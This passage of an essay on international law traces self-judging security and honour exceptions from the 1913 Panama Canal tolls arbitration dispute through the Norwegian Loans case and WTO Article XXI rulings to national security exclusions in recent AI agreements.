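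Taft accepted the principle in public. At a luncheon of the International Peace Forum in New York on 4 January 1913, he said he would be "ashamed not to be willing" to arbitrate the meaning of a treaty with Britain once the two countries reached the exact issue (*Arbitrate Canal Tolls, Says Taft* (1913)). According to The New York Times (1913), more than a hundred diners cheered him repeatedly.

The Spectator (1913) reported Taft's later explanation that he had in mind a joint commission like the one that had settled the Alaskan boundary, which had three members from each side and no neutral umpire, whereas the 1908 treaty named the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The magazine also warned that Taft would probably be out of office before the dispute could be settled, that the Senate disliked arbitration, and that most Democrats supported the exemption.

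### Knox's reasons for waiting

Knox replied on 17 January in a despatch printed with the British notes in Knox, Innes and colleagues (1913), in *Panama Canal Tolls*. It was Knox, not Grey, who brought in the 1908 treaty, and he used it to argue for delay. He gave four main reasons:

- The treaty covered only disputes that diplomacy had failed to settle, and the two governments were still discussing this one.
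- No British ship had suffered any harm. Knox compared the act to the power to trespass on a neighbour's land, which gives the neighbour no claim until someone uses it.
- Some facts were still unknown. The United States had not yet written the regulations for coastal ships, and these might confine the exemption to genuine coastal trade.
- Grey had written without knowing of Taft's proclamation on tolls, issued the day before his note. The rate in it had been worked out as if coastal ships would pay, so the United States would bear the loss and foreign ships would not.

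The last point addressed Grey's fear that British ships would pay more to make up for the American exemption, but not his main argument, that charging British ships $1.20 a ton and American ships nothing was unequal however the rate was calculated. Knox wrote that he did not need to discuss the meaning of the 1901 treaty for the time being, although Britain wanted arbitrators to decide that question.

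The first reason had a firmer basis, because the 1908 treaty, like the 1903 agreement, set no limit on how long talks could last. But the excuse would not have lasted indefinitely here, because Knox could not have called the injury hypothetical once the canal opened and British ships began to pay tolls.

Knox proposed that a commission of inquiry, of the kind planned in the unratified Taft–Knox treaty of 1911, examine any facts the two governments disputed. Such a commission could only report and recommend. Knox added that the United States was ready to ratify the treaty if Britain was, but he did not say whether he meant the treaty as signed or as the Senate had amended it. The amended version excluded "purely governmental policy" from arbitration, a phrase that fitted canal tolls better than any of the three exceptions did.

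### Whether anyone pleaded vital interests or honour

In his despatch, Knox did not plead vital interests, independence or honour, although he could have done so over the warships that protected the canal. The canal's defence was as close to a vital interest as anything in the dispute. He thought it "inconceivable" that the United States should pay tolls on these ships, and assumed that Britain had not meant to include them.

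He also did not invoke the exception for the interests of third parties. Grey had complained that Panama's government ships would pass free under its 1903 treaty with the United States, so an award could have affected Panama. Knox called this complaint a complete surprise and said he did not believe Britain wanted to arbitrate it.

In his Senate speech of 21 January, Root, who had negotiated the 1908 treaty, read out the clause containing the exceptions and said that canal tolls did not affect any nation's vital interests, or the independence or honour of Britain or the United States. He was arguing for arbitration, so he was not neutral, but he had also publicly defended the exception for grave national questions. Since he saw no vital interest in the tolls, another American minister would have had trouble claiming one.

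Senate opponents of arbitration mostly argued instead that tolls on American ships were America's own business. Senator Cullom said that Congress could set a toll without reference to any treaty, according to *Panama Canal*, a press cable of January 1913. Root replied that the treaty had made tolls a matter of international duty. He said that nobody disputed the right of the United States to let its own ships through free, and that the question was whether it could then charge British ones.

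Senator Townsend came closest to invoking a vital interest. The same cable reports his view that America might as well abandon the Monroe Doctrine as consent to arbitration. But he was one senator speaking to the press, and the government did not adopt his argument.

Knox may have avoided the exceptions because he had tried to remove them in his own treaties of 1911, and because Taft had just promised to arbitrate. People would also have ridiculed a claim that $1.2 million a year in coastal tolls affected the nation's honour. Above all, he did not need the exceptions. He could say that the time for arbitration had not come, and if it did come, a third of the senators plus one could stop the case by rejecting the special agreement.

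### Britain's reply and the renewal of the treaty

Britain answered Knox at the end of February, a few days before Taft left office. The New York Times printed the text in *Canal Toll Protest Is Just, Says Grey* (1913). The British government denied that a country had to wait for actual damage when another country's law infringed its treaty rights. It said Taft's proclamation made no difference, because the act exempted coastal ships outright and gave the president no power to remove the exemption. It argued that the dispute was "clearly one which falls within the meaning of Article 1" of the 1908 treaty, and that it would be better to settle it before the canal opened.

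Unlike the offer in November, this was a claim under the arbitration treaty. Britain also said in the note that arbitration would be unnecessary if the United States met British objections to the act. Knox left the reply to the incoming administration of Woodrow Wilson, and the correspondence stopped for a year.

Meanwhile, the 1908 treaty was due to expire in June 1913, and the two governments signed a five-year extension on 31 May. The extension, like similar ones for other countries, needed the Senate's consent, which gave senators who opposed arbitration of the tolls an opportunity. In February 1914 George Chamberlain of Oregon moved to exempt several subjects from arbitration at The Hague, including the admission of foreigners, the Monroe Doctrine and the canal tolls. The debate was bitter. According to Taranaki Daily News' *American Politics* (1914), James O'Gorman of New York accused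 the Carnegie peace endowment of a corrupt plan for a British alliance. Root, the endowment's president, took this as a personal insult.

The Senate rejected Chamberlain's exclusions by a majority of more than two-thirds, according to a cable of 21 February in the Wairarapa Age's *Arbitration Treaties* (1914). Two years earlier, the Senate had added exclusions for immigration and the Monroe Doctrine to the Taft–Knox treaties. The renewed treaties still kept the three exceptions for vital interests, independence and national honour, as well as the Senate's vote on each special agreement, so a senator could vote against Chamberlain's exclusions without agreeing to arbitrate the tolls.

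Many senators apparently did not intend to let the tolls dispute go to arbitration. *The Repeal of the Provision of the Panama Canal Act* (1914), an editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that a majority in Congress wanted arbitration but that fewer than two-thirds of the Senate would have consented to it, although more than two-thirds had refused to exclude the tolls from the treaty. Chamberlain's amendment is still useful evidence of how senators read the clause, because he would have had less reason to name the tolls if he had thought the exception for vital interests already covered them.

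### How Wilson obtained the repeal

On 5 March 1914, within two weeks of that vote, Wilson asked Congress to repeal the exemption, which his party's 1912 platform had supported. He called the exemption a mistaken economic policy and a plain breach of the 1901 treaty, but asked members to repeal it "without raising the question whether we were right or wrong", because every other country read the treaty as Britain did. He added that without repeal he would not know how to deal with "other matters of even greater delicacy". He did not mention arbitration or the 1908 treaty.

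The House voted 200 to 173 on 27 March to take up the bill (Voteview's *63rd Congress > House > Vote 101*) and soon passed it. The Senate debated it for three months. Opponents offered amendments, which failed by about ten votes, with thirteen Republicans voting with the Democrats. Senators also repeatedly suggested arbitration, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Panama Tolls* (1914). The Senate passed the bill 50 to 35 on 11 June (the Dominion's *Panama Canal Tolls* (1914)), and Wilson signed it four days later, two months before the canal opened.

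To get the repeal passed, its supporters had accepted a proviso that the United States was not giving up any right it might have to exempt its ships. The journal's editors thought the proviso was meant to win over senators who disliked the exemption as a subsidy but did not think it broke the treaty. Britain therefore got equal tolls, but the United States did not admit that the treaty required them.

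### Whether the treaty failed

The 1908 treaty arguably failed, because its main purpose was to send disputes about treaties to judges and no judge heard this one. The journal's editors called it a purely legal question and thought arbitration would have been the best solution. Britain first offered arbitration and then requested it under Article 1, but never received an answer to its second note. American ministers did not have to invoke an exception or refuse openly. The proviso also left a future Congress free to restore the exemption, which the editors thought it might do if the canal made a profit.

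A supporter of the treaty could answer that the United States gave up the exemption because it could not comfortably keep it while refusing arbitration. Sir Edward Fry had defended weak treaties on similar grounds in 1907, citing their moral value. John Hay could refuse arbitration with Colombia in 1904 without invoking an exception, because the two countries had no general arbitration treaty. But a government that has signed one has to explain why its promise does not apply. Its opponents at home can attack that explanation, and giving up the disputed policy may eventually become easier than defending the refusal.

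Some of what happened fits this account well. Root built his speech on the treaty and told the Senate that the country had to arbitrate or "retire from the position". He asked what other nations would think if it refused to arbitrate the first time it feared losing a case about the meaning of a treaty. Of the senators quoted in *Panama Canal*, Bacon thought the country had to arbitrate, while Stone, who opposed arbitration, preferred repeal as the lesser evil. Stone's answer is the best piece of evidence for this reading. Theodore Roosevelt also expected the United States to arbitrate the tolls and argued that it should not make such promises without meaning to keep them (Roosevelt (1912), in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Lewis Nixon*).

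But the evidence suggests that Wilson, whose decision mattered most, had reasons other than the arbitration treaty. His message relied on the 1901 treaty and on foreign opinion of it. A broken promise of equal tolls would have embarrassed the United States even if the two countries had never signed an arbitration treaty. Many people took the "other matters" to mean the crisis in Mexico, where Wilson wanted British cooperation. Grey denied in the Commons on 29 June 1914 that there had been any bargain or diplomatic pressure, and said that no correspondence had passed since Wilson took office. If he was right, Britain had not pressed its claim to arbitration for more than a year before the repeal. Some members of Congress also opposed the exemption simply because it subsidised an industry that already had a legal monopoly.

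The comparison with Colombia also has limits. Colombia was much weaker than Britain, and its complaint about the secession of Panama was more political than Britain's complaint about tolls. Even under an arbitration treaty, Hay might have refused to arbitrate by pleading a vital interest.

The 1908 treaty probably made some difference as a supporting argument for repeal. It gave Root words that the Senate had approved, and it made repeal look like the more dignified of two ways to back down. In 1907, supporters of the exceptions had no example of a reluctant government that gave way because of its treaty, and this dispute comes closer to being one than any of the Hague cases. To show that the treaty was decisive, a historian would need letters in which Wilson or wavering senators said they supported repeal to avoid either arbitration or an open refusal of it.

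The political damage also depended on conditions that few other treaty partners could count on. Britain was a great power whose goodwill Washington wanted. The American government had to defend itself in an open legislature where the treaty's negotiator sat. Knox's plea for more time would have failed once the canal opened. A government that claimed national honour instead would have faced no such deadline, and could have maintained its claim for as long as its voters agreed.

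## Later courts and clauses that let a state judge for itself

No tribunal before 1914 had to decide whether a government had wrongly pleaded its honour or vital interests. States later created standing courts, the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1922 and the International Court of Justice in 1946. A state could accept these courts' jurisdiction in advance, and another government could then sue it without negotiating a special agreement. If the state claimed that it alone could decide whether an exception applied, the case was already before the judges, who had to consider whether such a state had promised anything. The German delegates at The Hague had raised that doubt in 1907.

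### Whether a self-judged duty is a duty

In 1929 Robert Wilson wrote that a self-judging clause required a state only to consider the question in good faith. By then, some governments were letting others decide. Germany's 1921 treaty with Switzerland allowed a party to plead its independence, its territorial integrity or "other vital interests of the highest importance". If the other party disputed the plea, arbitrators decided whether it was well founded. Britain kept to the older form. Wilson reports that the Dutch government delayed renewing its treaty with Britain, hoping for a broader one, but the British would not change their position.

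Hersch Lauterpacht, an international lawyer then teaching in London, went further than Wilson in *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933). He argued that judges can apply the law to important disputes as well as to minor ones, and that a dispute is usually "political" because a government does not want the law applied to it. He also argued that a duty does not legally bind a state that is free to decide how far the duty extends.

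Wilson thought a small duty survived, while Lauterpacht thought none did. In an ordinary contract, a man who promises to pay for a portrait unless he would rather not has promised nothing. But if he promises to pay unless he considers it a poor likeness, he breaks his word by rejecting a portrait he privately thinks is good. American courts enforce contracts of the second kind and require the buyer's dissatisfaction to be honest. The exceptions of 1903 resemble the second promise, since a government had to believe that its honour or vital interests were involved. Lauterpacht's argument is therefore more convincing if nobody has the power to ask whether the belief is honest.

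### The American reservation of 1946

Under Article 36 of its Statute, the International Court of Justice can hear legal disputes between states that have declared in advance that they accept its jurisdiction. The United States made such a declaration in August 1946 but excluded disputes about matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction, "as determined by the United States of America". Senator Tom Connally of Texas had proposed the quoted words, and the Senate adopted them although some people doubted that they were compatible with the Statute.

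Under the Anglo-French agreement, a government could always refuse a special agreement, but a state that had accepted the new court's jurisdiction could not refuse in this way. The Senate therefore wrote the power to refuse into the declaration.

France used similar words in 1949, excluding matters within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". By 1957 Mexico, Pakistan, India, South Africa and Liberia also had such reservations. India and South Africa had cancelled earlier declarations to add them. In April 1957 Britain excluded questions that, in its own opinion, affected its national security.

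### How Norway used the French reservation

The first test concerned bonds that the Norwegian state and two banks sold in France and other countries between 1885 and 1909. France maintained that the borrowers had promised to repay in gold. Norway stopped exchanging its banknotes for gold in 1914, and a law of 1923 let debtors postpone payment if a creditor refused notes at face value. The French government first complained in 1925. Over the next thirty years it proposed sending the dispute to a commission of experts, to arbitration or to the International Court, but Norway replied that the bondholders should sue in Norwegian courts. In July 1955 France brought the case before the Court.

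Norway's declaration contained no exception for domestic matters. But both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only on condition of reciprocity, meaning towards states that had accepted the same obligation. Norway argued first that the loans came under Norwegian law, not international law. It added that if the judges had any doubt about that, it would rely on France's own reservation.

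On 6 July 1957, in the *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans*, the International Court of Justice decided by twelve votes to three that it could not hear the case. It reasoned that it had jurisdiction only where the French and Norwegian declarations overlapped, and the French one was narrower. Norway could therefore exclude any dispute that it understood to be essentially within its own jurisdiction. The Court did not examine whether this dispute actually met that description.

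France had tried to avoid the reservation in two ways. It pointed out that both countries had joined the Hague convention of 1907 on contract debts, which in its view made such debts an international matter. The Court answered that the convention only barred a creditor state from using force before trying arbitration, and was not meant to introduce compulsory arbitration. France also referred to its 1904 arbitration convention with Norway and to a general treaty of 1928 on settling disputes. The Court replied that France had based its application on the two declarations, and that it would not look for another basis.

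France thus lost because of a reservation it had adopted for its own protection. Under the rule of reciprocity, when a state made a self-judging reservation, any state it sued could invoke it too. The Pan-American plan of 1890, by contrast, had freed only the state that invoked its exception from the duty to arbitrate.

The United States soon had the same problem. In 1957 it sued Bulgaria for shooting down an Israeli airliner with American passengers on board. Bulgaria invoked the American reservation, and the United States withdrew the case in 1960. France had already dropped the self-judging words from its reservation in 1959. The American reservation lasted until the United States ended its acceptance of the International Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1985–86.

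### Lauterpacht's separate opinion

By 1957 Lauterpacht was a judge of the Court. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1957), he agreed that the Court could not hear the Norwegian case, but for a different reason. He thought the reservation invalidated France's entire acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so France had no declaration on which to sue anyone.

Lauterpacht's first ground was Article 36(6) of the Statute, which provides that the Court decides any dispute over its own jurisdiction, whereas under the reservation the French government would decide it. He thought it a merely verbal argument to say that the Court still makes a decision when it accepts a government's claim, because the judges would only be recording the government's decision. In his view, states could accept the Court's jurisdiction as narrowly as they liked, but the Court had to determine whether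 a case fell within that acceptance.

His second ground would apply even without a Statute. He argued that a party that can determine whether its obligation exists has undertaken no obligation, and that its declaration expresses only a political purpose. He drew on contract law. The French Civil Code voided any obligation that depended on a condition the debtor could fulfil or not at will, which French lawyers call a potestative condition. French courts had also refused to enforce a contract to buy goods at a price the parties would agree later. Courts in some other countries would fix a reasonable price, but the French reservation prevented the International Court from supplying any comparable standard.

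This argument depended on the breadth of the excluded subject. If France had kept the right to judge only a narrow class of disputes, such as those about its coinage, it would still have had a duty in all other cases. But Lauterpacht thought that a government could plausibly describe almost any dispute as domestic, because states mostly act on their own territory and under their own laws. Even disputes over territory might be excluded. In 1955 Argentina had given Britain's exclusion of domestic questions as one reason for refusing to take their Antarctic dispute to the Court.

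Lauterpacht then considered whether the duty to act in good faith could save the declaration. He had thought so when he wrote a 1953 report on treaties for the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, but he now changed his mind. Good faith imposed a legal limit, he wrote, only if someone impartial could find that a government had exceeded it. The governments that used these reservations accepted that they should act honestly but had kept the right to judge their own honesty. To decide that a claim was so unreasonable that it must be dishonest, the Court might also have to examine the dispute it had no power to hear.

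Norway itself had taken the milder view. It accepted that a government had to interpret the reservation in good faith, and said that the Court could continue with a case if a government invoked the reservation over a matter that was plainly not domestic. Norway could make this concession because it was confident that its own claim was reasonable.

### The replies to him

The majority replied that neither party had questioned the reservation. France maintained it and Norway relied on it, so the Court gave effect to it without deciding whether it was valid. Lauterpacht answered that this silence proved nothing, because the state that wrote such a reservation would hardly attack it and the state using it as a defence had no reason to. The Court's approach settled the case with little controversy, but it might never have brought the Court to the question of validity.

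John Read, a Canadian judge who dissented, read "as understood" as requiring a genuine understanding, so that a government had to show that someone could reasonably regard the dispute as domestic. He thought Norway had not shown this. His reading would preserve the declaration, but it would give the Court a power that the French government had apparently meant to withhold. A French parliamentary rapporteur had assured the Chamber that the reservation safeguarded French sovereignty "in all spheres and in all circumstances".

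The Court could also have struck out only the offending words and kept the rest of the declaration. Lauterpacht accepted that judges may do this with a minor clause, but he thought that France would not have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without these words. Removing them would have bound France to a promise it had refused to make. It would also, oddly, have given France the right to sue because its own reservation was invalid.

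Others defended such declarations for their moral value, as Sir Edward Fry had defended the weak general rule in 1907. They said that enlightened governments would not invoke a reservation lightly. Lauterpacht replied that stressing a promise's moral value partly conceded that it had no legal force. He also saw little evidence that governments were reluctant to invoke such reservations. Norway had made no self-judging reservation, but it invoked France's when France sued.

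The hardest objection for Lauterpacht was that most treaties had no court to enforce them, yet everyone agreed that they were binding. He answered that an ordinary treaty fixes the content of the duty, and neither side has the right to impose its own reading on the other. The difference is real, but his argument explains what a court can enforce better than what a government owes, because a government that lies about its vital interests still breaks its word, whether or not a judge can say so.

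He said something similar about the arbitration treaties made before 1914. He wrote that people generally understood their exceptions for honour and independence to let each party decide for itself, but that it was pedantic to ask whether these treaties were valid, because they did not come under the Statute. In his view they lacked "effective legal obligation", served as a basis for a special agreement if both sides wanted one, and had never been applied against an unwilling defendant. The Hague cases from 1904 to 1914 support his last point. But he judged the treaties only by whether they could bring an unwilling state before a tribunal. They could also support a political argument, as when Elihu Root used one in the Senate in 1913 to argue against the canal tolls exemption.

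Lauterpacht also saw the self-judging reservation as a step backwards. He found that perhaps six of the more than two hundred treaties in a United Nations survey covering 1928 to 1948 let a party decide for itself whether it had to submit a dispute. Such clauses had nearly disappeared from arbitration treaties before the Senate revived them for the new court.

### The security exception in the trade agreement of 1947

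In July 1947, less than a year after the Senate had adopted its reservation, American officials debated a similar clause for a planned world trade charter. The charter never came into force, but governments used much of its text in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XXI allows a country to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also come under one of three headings:

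- nuclear materials;
- the arms trade and supplies for armed forces;
- action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

*Russia* (2019), a panel report of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has administered the agreement since 1995, reconstructs the drafting. A draft of February 1947 contained similar headings but not the words "it considers". The War Department's representative on the American delegation wanted each country to interpret the whole exception for itself, free from the charter's rules on disputes. Others feared that countries would use this power to escape the charter altogether, and one delegate said it would be better to abandon the charter than to accept this. The delegation voted against the War Department. The American proposal let a country judge whether its action was necessary, but not whether the action came under one of the headings.

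At a meeting in Geneva on 24 July, the Dutch delegate asked what an "emergency" was. He said that because several peace treaties were still unsigned, the Netherlands might claim an emergency and protect its farmers to secure its food supply. The American delegate replied that the drafters had limited the exception because a general one for security interests would permit "anything under the sun". By an emergency they meant a situation like that of 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but already had to control its trade.

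Australia asked whether the exception would come under the charter's provisions on disputes, and the American delegate said that it would. But he added that nobody could claim a country acting under the exception was violating the charter, and that another country could seek some kind of redress only if the action harmed it. The panel cited this exchange to show that the drafters had not put the exception beyond review. The exchange also gives some support to the later American position, because the delegate seemed to expect a complaint about harm rather than a finding of violation.

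No panel interpreted Article XXI of the GATT until 2019, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a set of teaching materials. Until 1989 a GATT panel needed the consent of all members, so the accused member could prevent a case from starting.

### Good-faith review at the International Court

In 1986 the International Court decided a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States for supporting armed rebels, mining Nicaraguan ports and imposing a trade embargo. A 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries made an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court contrasted this with Article XXI of GATT, which covers action that a country "considers" necessary. Because the 1956 treaty lacked that word, the judges decided for themselves whether the mining and the embargo had been necessary, and found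 that they had not.

This reasoning supports an objective reading of the 1903 exceptions, which also lacked such words. However, a court would have had to weigh it against the common understanding that each government decided for itself whether an exception applied.

In 1986 the Court did not need to decide how far judges could review a clause that did include such words. It came closer to that question in 2008, in a case between Djibouti and France. Djibouti had asked for the French file on Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead in Djibouti in 1995. Under a convention on legal assistance, a state could refuse a request if it considered that complying was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents.

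France argued that only France could assess its essential interests. The Court agreed that the convention gave France very wide discretion, but held that France still had to use it in good faith. The judges therefore checked whether the convention allowed France's reason for refusing and whether the proper French authority had made the decision, and found that both conditions were met. But another article required France to tell Djibouti its reasons, and the Court found that France had broken the convention by not doing so.

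Lauterpacht had thought this kind of review impossible in 1957. An important difference between the cases is that France had consented to the Court's jurisdiction over Djibouti's request, so its self-judging clause limited a duty to provide assistance, not the Court's power to hear the case. In the Norwegian case, the Court would have had to review a government's good faith to establish that it had any power at all. The 2008 review was also light enough that a government with an honest but exaggerated fear for its security would pass it, and a dishonest one with a well-drafted explanation might too.

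### Russia and Ukraine at the WTO

After relations between Russia and Ukraine broke down in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and other countries. From January 2016, lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan or the Kyrgyz Republic had to enter Russia from Belarus, carrying special seals and registration cards. From July 2016, Russia banned some of these goods from crossing unless it approved a request from the destination country's government. Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016.

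Russia barely defended the restrictions under the ordinary trade rules. It argued that once a country invoked Article XXI, a panel could only note that it had done so. The United States, a third party, agreed with Russia on the main point. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but considered the question non-justiciable, because no legal standard existed for judging what a country considers its essential security. Most of the other governments wanted some review, though they disagreed on how much. Singapore thought that even the existence of an emergency was inherently subjective.

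The panel began with the power of any tribunal to determine its own jurisdiction. It then set out three readings of the words "which it considers". They could apply only to whether an action was necessary, or also to what a country's essential security interests were, or to everything in the exception, including whether an emergency existed. The panel admitted that the grammar allowed the widest reading, but rejected it because the three headings were meant to limit a country's discretion and would serve no purpose if the country could also decide whether they applied. Like Lauterpacht, it objected to a "potestative condition", under which a member's obligations would depend on its own will.

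For each part of the exception, the panel then asked who should decide and how closely it should look:

| Part of the exception | Who decides | The panel's test | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or other emergency in international relations | The panel | Armed conflict, actual or latent, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state | Met since 2014 |
| Action taken during it | The panel | A comparison of dates | Met |
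| Essential security interests | The state, in good faith | The state must describe them well enough to show that they are genuine | "Minimally satisfactory" |
| Link between the action and those interests | The state, subject to a check by the panel | The action must not be implausible as a way of protecting them | Met |
| Necessity of the action | The state | None | Left to Russia |

The first test limited the exception most. Political or economic quarrels, however serious, did not count as an emergency unless they gave rise to military interests or interests in maintaining law and public order. The panel easily found an emergency in this case because the UN General Assembly had recognised by December 2016 that the situation involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel did not consider who was responsible for the conflict, so a state could rely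 on an emergency that it had helped to create.

Russia had been reluctant to name the emergency. It put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about unrest in a neighbouring country, loss of control over the border, and refugees. When the panel asked how closely this matched the real situation, Russia's representative said the case was hypothetical to avoid disclosing information, and referred to a passage in one of Ukraine's own reports about Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel accepted this, reasoning that the closer an emergency is to war, the less a state needs to explain about its security interests, because they are obvious. A state that relied on a less typical emergency would have to explain more.

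The panel's check on good faith was also modest. A member could not relabel its ordinary trade interests as security interests, and its measures could not be so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe they were meant to protect those interests. But the panel did not ask whether Russia could have protected itself with less disruption to trade, as a court that required strict necessity normally would.

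The panel found that the exception covered the restrictions, so Russia won despite losing its main argument. WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019. A case note, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, observes that it was unusual for a WTO complaint to end without a finding that the defendant had broken any rule. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, see the ruling as a way for later panels to review abuses of security exceptions, since it denied members the power to decide everything for themselves.

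In the invented quarantine dispute, France could call its harbour a vital interest because the navy took on coal there. That would not be enough under Article XXI as the panel read it. In peacetime, with no crisis in its relations with Britain, France could not show an emergency, so the panel would never consider France's opinion about the harbour. The Anglo-French agreement did not require an emergency or any other outside fact that a tribunal could check first. If a tribunal could test only France's good faith, France would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the case from arbitrators.

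### The American tariffs on steel and aluminium

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. It argued that cheap imports were weakening industries on which its national security depended. On 9 December 2022, WTO panels ruled against it in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. They too rejected the argument that Article XXI was entirely self-judging. The panels did not find the worldwide overproduction of steel and aluminium, which the United States had cited, grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. Later that month another panel reached a similar result on an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled as made in China.

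Together with the Russian case, these rulings suggest that the outcome depends mainly on whether an emergency exists. Russia described its interests vaguely but could point to a war, while the United States explained much more fully why it needed a steel industry but had no comparable emergency. A country with a sincere security concern can therefore lose if the concern develops slowly in peacetime. This is one reason to think the American objection is more than an excuse for protecting industry.

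The United States rejected the rulings. It had told the panel in the Russian case that every member had an "inherent right" to decide on its own essential security and that such questions were political. Its own delegation had voted against so wide a power in 1947. According to the minutes that the WTO panel cites, some members thought then that the United States would not need it in practice.

In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of its members. While an appeal is pending, the WTO cannot adopt a panel's report, so the rulings did not become binding. Although a WTO member cannot prevent a panel from hearing a complaint, it can now keep the panel's decision from taking effect by appealing it.

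In 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on steel and aluminium from most countries to 50 per cent, again on grounds of national security, and maintained that the WTO could not review such questions. In early 2026 the Appellate Body still had no members. Some governments, but not the United States, had agreed to send appeals to arbitrators in the meantime.

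## Security exceptions in agreements on artificial intelligence

Governments have also put security exceptions into their first agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). A human-rights convention of 2024 does not cover national security or national defence, and a digital trade agreement of 2020 lets each government decide what its own security requires. A draft treaty that researchers wrote in 2025 to prevent superintelligent AI has no such exception, but it gives the United States and China vetoes that could have a similar effect.

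The exceptions of 1903 excused a government only from arbitration. In the hypothetical quarantine dispute, France could have refused arbitration, but it would still have had to treat British ships as the old commercial treaty required. In the two AI agreements that governments have signed, the exception removes the underlying duty, so a government that properly relies on it does not breach the agreement.

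### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe that had taken part in the negotiations could also sign, and the United States did so that day. The convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The European Union had not ratified it by June 2025, when the European Commission (2025) proposed that it do so. It is unclear whether enough signatories had ratified the convention by late 2026.

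Parties to the convention must ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but can choose other suitable measures for the rest of the private sector.

The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) has two exclusions for security, both in Article 3. Under the second paragraph, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding" that the activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The fourth paragraph excludes national defence altogether, without conditions. A government that can describe border surveillance as defence rather than security therefore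 avoids even those conditions. A third exclusion, for research on systems not yet available for use, could also cover much security work, although it does not apply to testing that might interfere with human rights.

Suppose an interior ministry uses AI to scan travel records and pick out people for questioning. Journalists who have criticised the government keep appearing on its lists, and some of them are citizens of a neighbouring country that is also party to the agreement. When the neighbour complains, the ministry replies that the system protects national security.

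The neighbour has two good arguments. The convention has no wording that makes each party the judge of its own security interests, and the International Court of Justice treated the absence of such wording as important in Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986. The neighbour can also argue that singling out journalists violates human-rights law, so the ministry has not kept to the understanding. But the consequence is uncertain. If the understanding is a condition, the ministry loses the exemption and must apply the whole convention. If it is only a reminder of duties under other treaties, the exemption survives and the neighbour has to complain under those treaties.

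No tribunal has the power to choose between these readings. Article 29 requires parties to seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means "of their choice". They can take the dispute to the Conference of the Parties, where all the member governments meet, but the Conference can only make recommendations and help them reach a friendly settlement. The ministry's view will therefore usually prevail, as a government's view of its honour did under the 1903 agreement.

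A neighbouring state may never learn that an excluded system exists. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and companies. The reporting duty does not mention the exclusions, so a government need not list what it has left out. Each party must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance with the convention. That body might ask whether a system really concerned national security, but if the system did, the convention would not require the party to apply its rules to it, and the body would have no compliance to oversee.

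The convention does prevent a government from reserving the decision to itself with words like those the US Senate adopted in 1946, because it allows no reservations except one for federal states. The neighbour can therefore always argue that the ministry has misread the exemption, even if it has nowhere to prove this. Its only other options are to negotiate, complain at the Conference or leave the convention on three months' notice.

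The reference to human-rights law has more force for some parties than for others. The journalists could take a member of the Council of Europe to the European Court of Human Rights, as could another member state, and the court can review a claim that national security justified interfering with the journalists' rights. Neither could take the United States there, because it is not subject to that court. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper that non-governmental organisations wrote during the negotiations, starts from the European Convention on Human Rights. It points out that a state has to ratify that convention before it can join the Council of Europe, and that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly wanted cooperation with other countries to rest on it as well.

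### The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* in 2020. It has been in force since January 2021, and South Korea joined in 2024. Its article on AI says that governments adopting frameworks for governing AI "shall endeavour" to take account of recognised principles such as transparency and fairness. This imposes very little, since a government that considered these principles and rejected them would probably have complied.

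A dispute about the AI article can nevertheless go to arbitration, although the article is very hard to break. An annex excludes four other articles from the agreement's procedures for settling disputes. They cover equal treatment of digital products, products that use cryptography, transfers of information across borders, and where companies must keep their computers. A second annex records that these four articles create no rights or obligations between the parties. The governments thus kept arbitrators away from the rules on data and computing, which probably matter more to AI companies than the AI article does.

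The security exception in the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* is self-judging: a government may apply measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and may withhold information if it determines that disclosure would harm them. The trade panel that decided Ukraine's complaint against Russia in 2019 held that similar words let the state decide what is necessary, but only in a war or other emergency. The agreement does not list such circumstances, so a government can invoke the exception in peacetime, even if no one else sees a danger.

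Arbitrators could probably still check whether the government acted in good faith. The next article in the agreement lets New Zealand give more favourable treatment to Māori, and it expressly bars arbitrators from interpreting the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The drafters could have written a similar bar into the security exception but did not. But the review would be difficult, because a government could refuse to hand over evidence on the ground that disclosing it would harm security. The arbitrators also need not follow the ruling in the Russian case, because they have to consider earlier trade rulings only on provisions that the agreement borrows from WTO law, and the WTO's security exception is not one of them.

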